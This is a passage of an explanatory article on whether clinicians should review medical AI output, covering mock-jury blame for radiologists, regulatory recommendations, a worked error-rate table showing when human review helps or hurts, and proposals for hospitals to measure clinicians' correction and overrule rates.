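But slightly more than half of the jurors still blamed the radiologist who had read the scan twice. They were also judging a case in which the AI was right, which is the kind that leads to a lawsuit. In the earlier screening example, the AI flagged 22 healthy women for every woman with cancer it flagged. A radiologist is right to dismiss most of those flags, but only the few mistaken dismissals will come before a jury. If radiologists respond by recalling every woman the AI flags, patients will have more unnecessary tests.

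The threat of blame could also make clinicians check an AI more carefully, if courts held them equally responsible for accepting wrong advice. The experiment covered only cases where clinicians disagreed with the AI, so it can't show whether jurors would punish wrongly accepting its advice more than wrongly rejecting it. Mock jurors also decide under study conditions, with no real defendant and no other jurors to persuade them, so a court might reach a different verdict.

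### Whether a clinician should have the final say

The FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review an AI's output before anyone acts on it, according to *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026). However, a 2026 article in *JAMA* argued that human involvement may eventually make results worse, and Toro-Tobon and colleagues object in *The BMJ* that this review makes doctors responsible for errors they can't reliably catch.

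The argument in *JAMA* holds even if clinicians remain as skilled as they are now. For example, a clinician might correct half of an AI's errors but also overrule 5% of its correct answers. As the AI improves, the clinician has fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to overrule. A more deferential clinician, who corrects a quarter of the errors and overrules 1% of the correct answers, helps less when the AI is poor but does less harm when it is excellent.

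| Errors by the AI alone | After review by the first clinician | After review by the more deferential clinician |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14.0% | 15.8% |
| 5% | 7.3% | 4.7% |
| 2% | 5.9% | 2.5% |

In general, review reduces errors only if

AI's error rate × share of its errors corrected > (1 − AI's error rate) × share of its correct answers overruled.

For the first clinician, the two sides are equal when the AI's error rate is about 9%. Below that, the hospital would make fewer errors by following the AI. Existing results suggest this is already true for some tasks. In the experiments with GPT-4 on written cases, for example, the model alone scored higher than the physicians who used it.

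The American Medical Association prefers the term "augmented intelligence" because it holds that AI should assist physicians, not replace them. The table probably leaves out part of what clinicians contribute. In a written case, someone has already questioned and examined the patient and decided which facts matter. Clinicians have to do this themselves at work, and the thyroid experiment showed how much an AI's answer can depend on the picture an operator chooses. The laboratory effect may also distort results on written cases, since doctors might do better with a real patient whom they can question again.

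The table also counts all errors as equally harmful, but a clinician's review may be worthwhile if it prevents one missed aggressive cancer, even if it leads to several unnecessary scans. Subset testing could identify the cases where review is most valuable, so a hospital could review only those.

Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe what reviewing an AI's result can involve. An endocrinologist scans a patient's thyroid and sees what looks like a harmless cyst, but the AI flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the AI's result may lead to an unnecessary biopsy. To overrule it, the doctor has to document the reasons and reassure the patient, and may be liable if the lump turns out to be cancer. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that clinicians who are already short of time can't be expected both to care for patients and to act as the final safeguard against a complex system's errors.

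This criticism does not imply that the AI should decide alone, since a doctor may still be needed to examine the patient and explain the choices. But if the doctor is unreliable at catching the AI's mistakes, a developer shouldn't count the doctor's review as a reason to accept a less accurate product.

A hospital could settle part of the dispute for its own patients by measuring how often its clinicians correct the AI's errors and how often they overrule its correct answers. It could estimate both rates by inserting cases with known diagnoses into routine work. If radiologists found only 30% of the inserted cancers that the AI had missed, compared with 70% when they worked without it, the hospital would have a reason to change how it presents the AI's output to them before relying on their review to keep patients safe.
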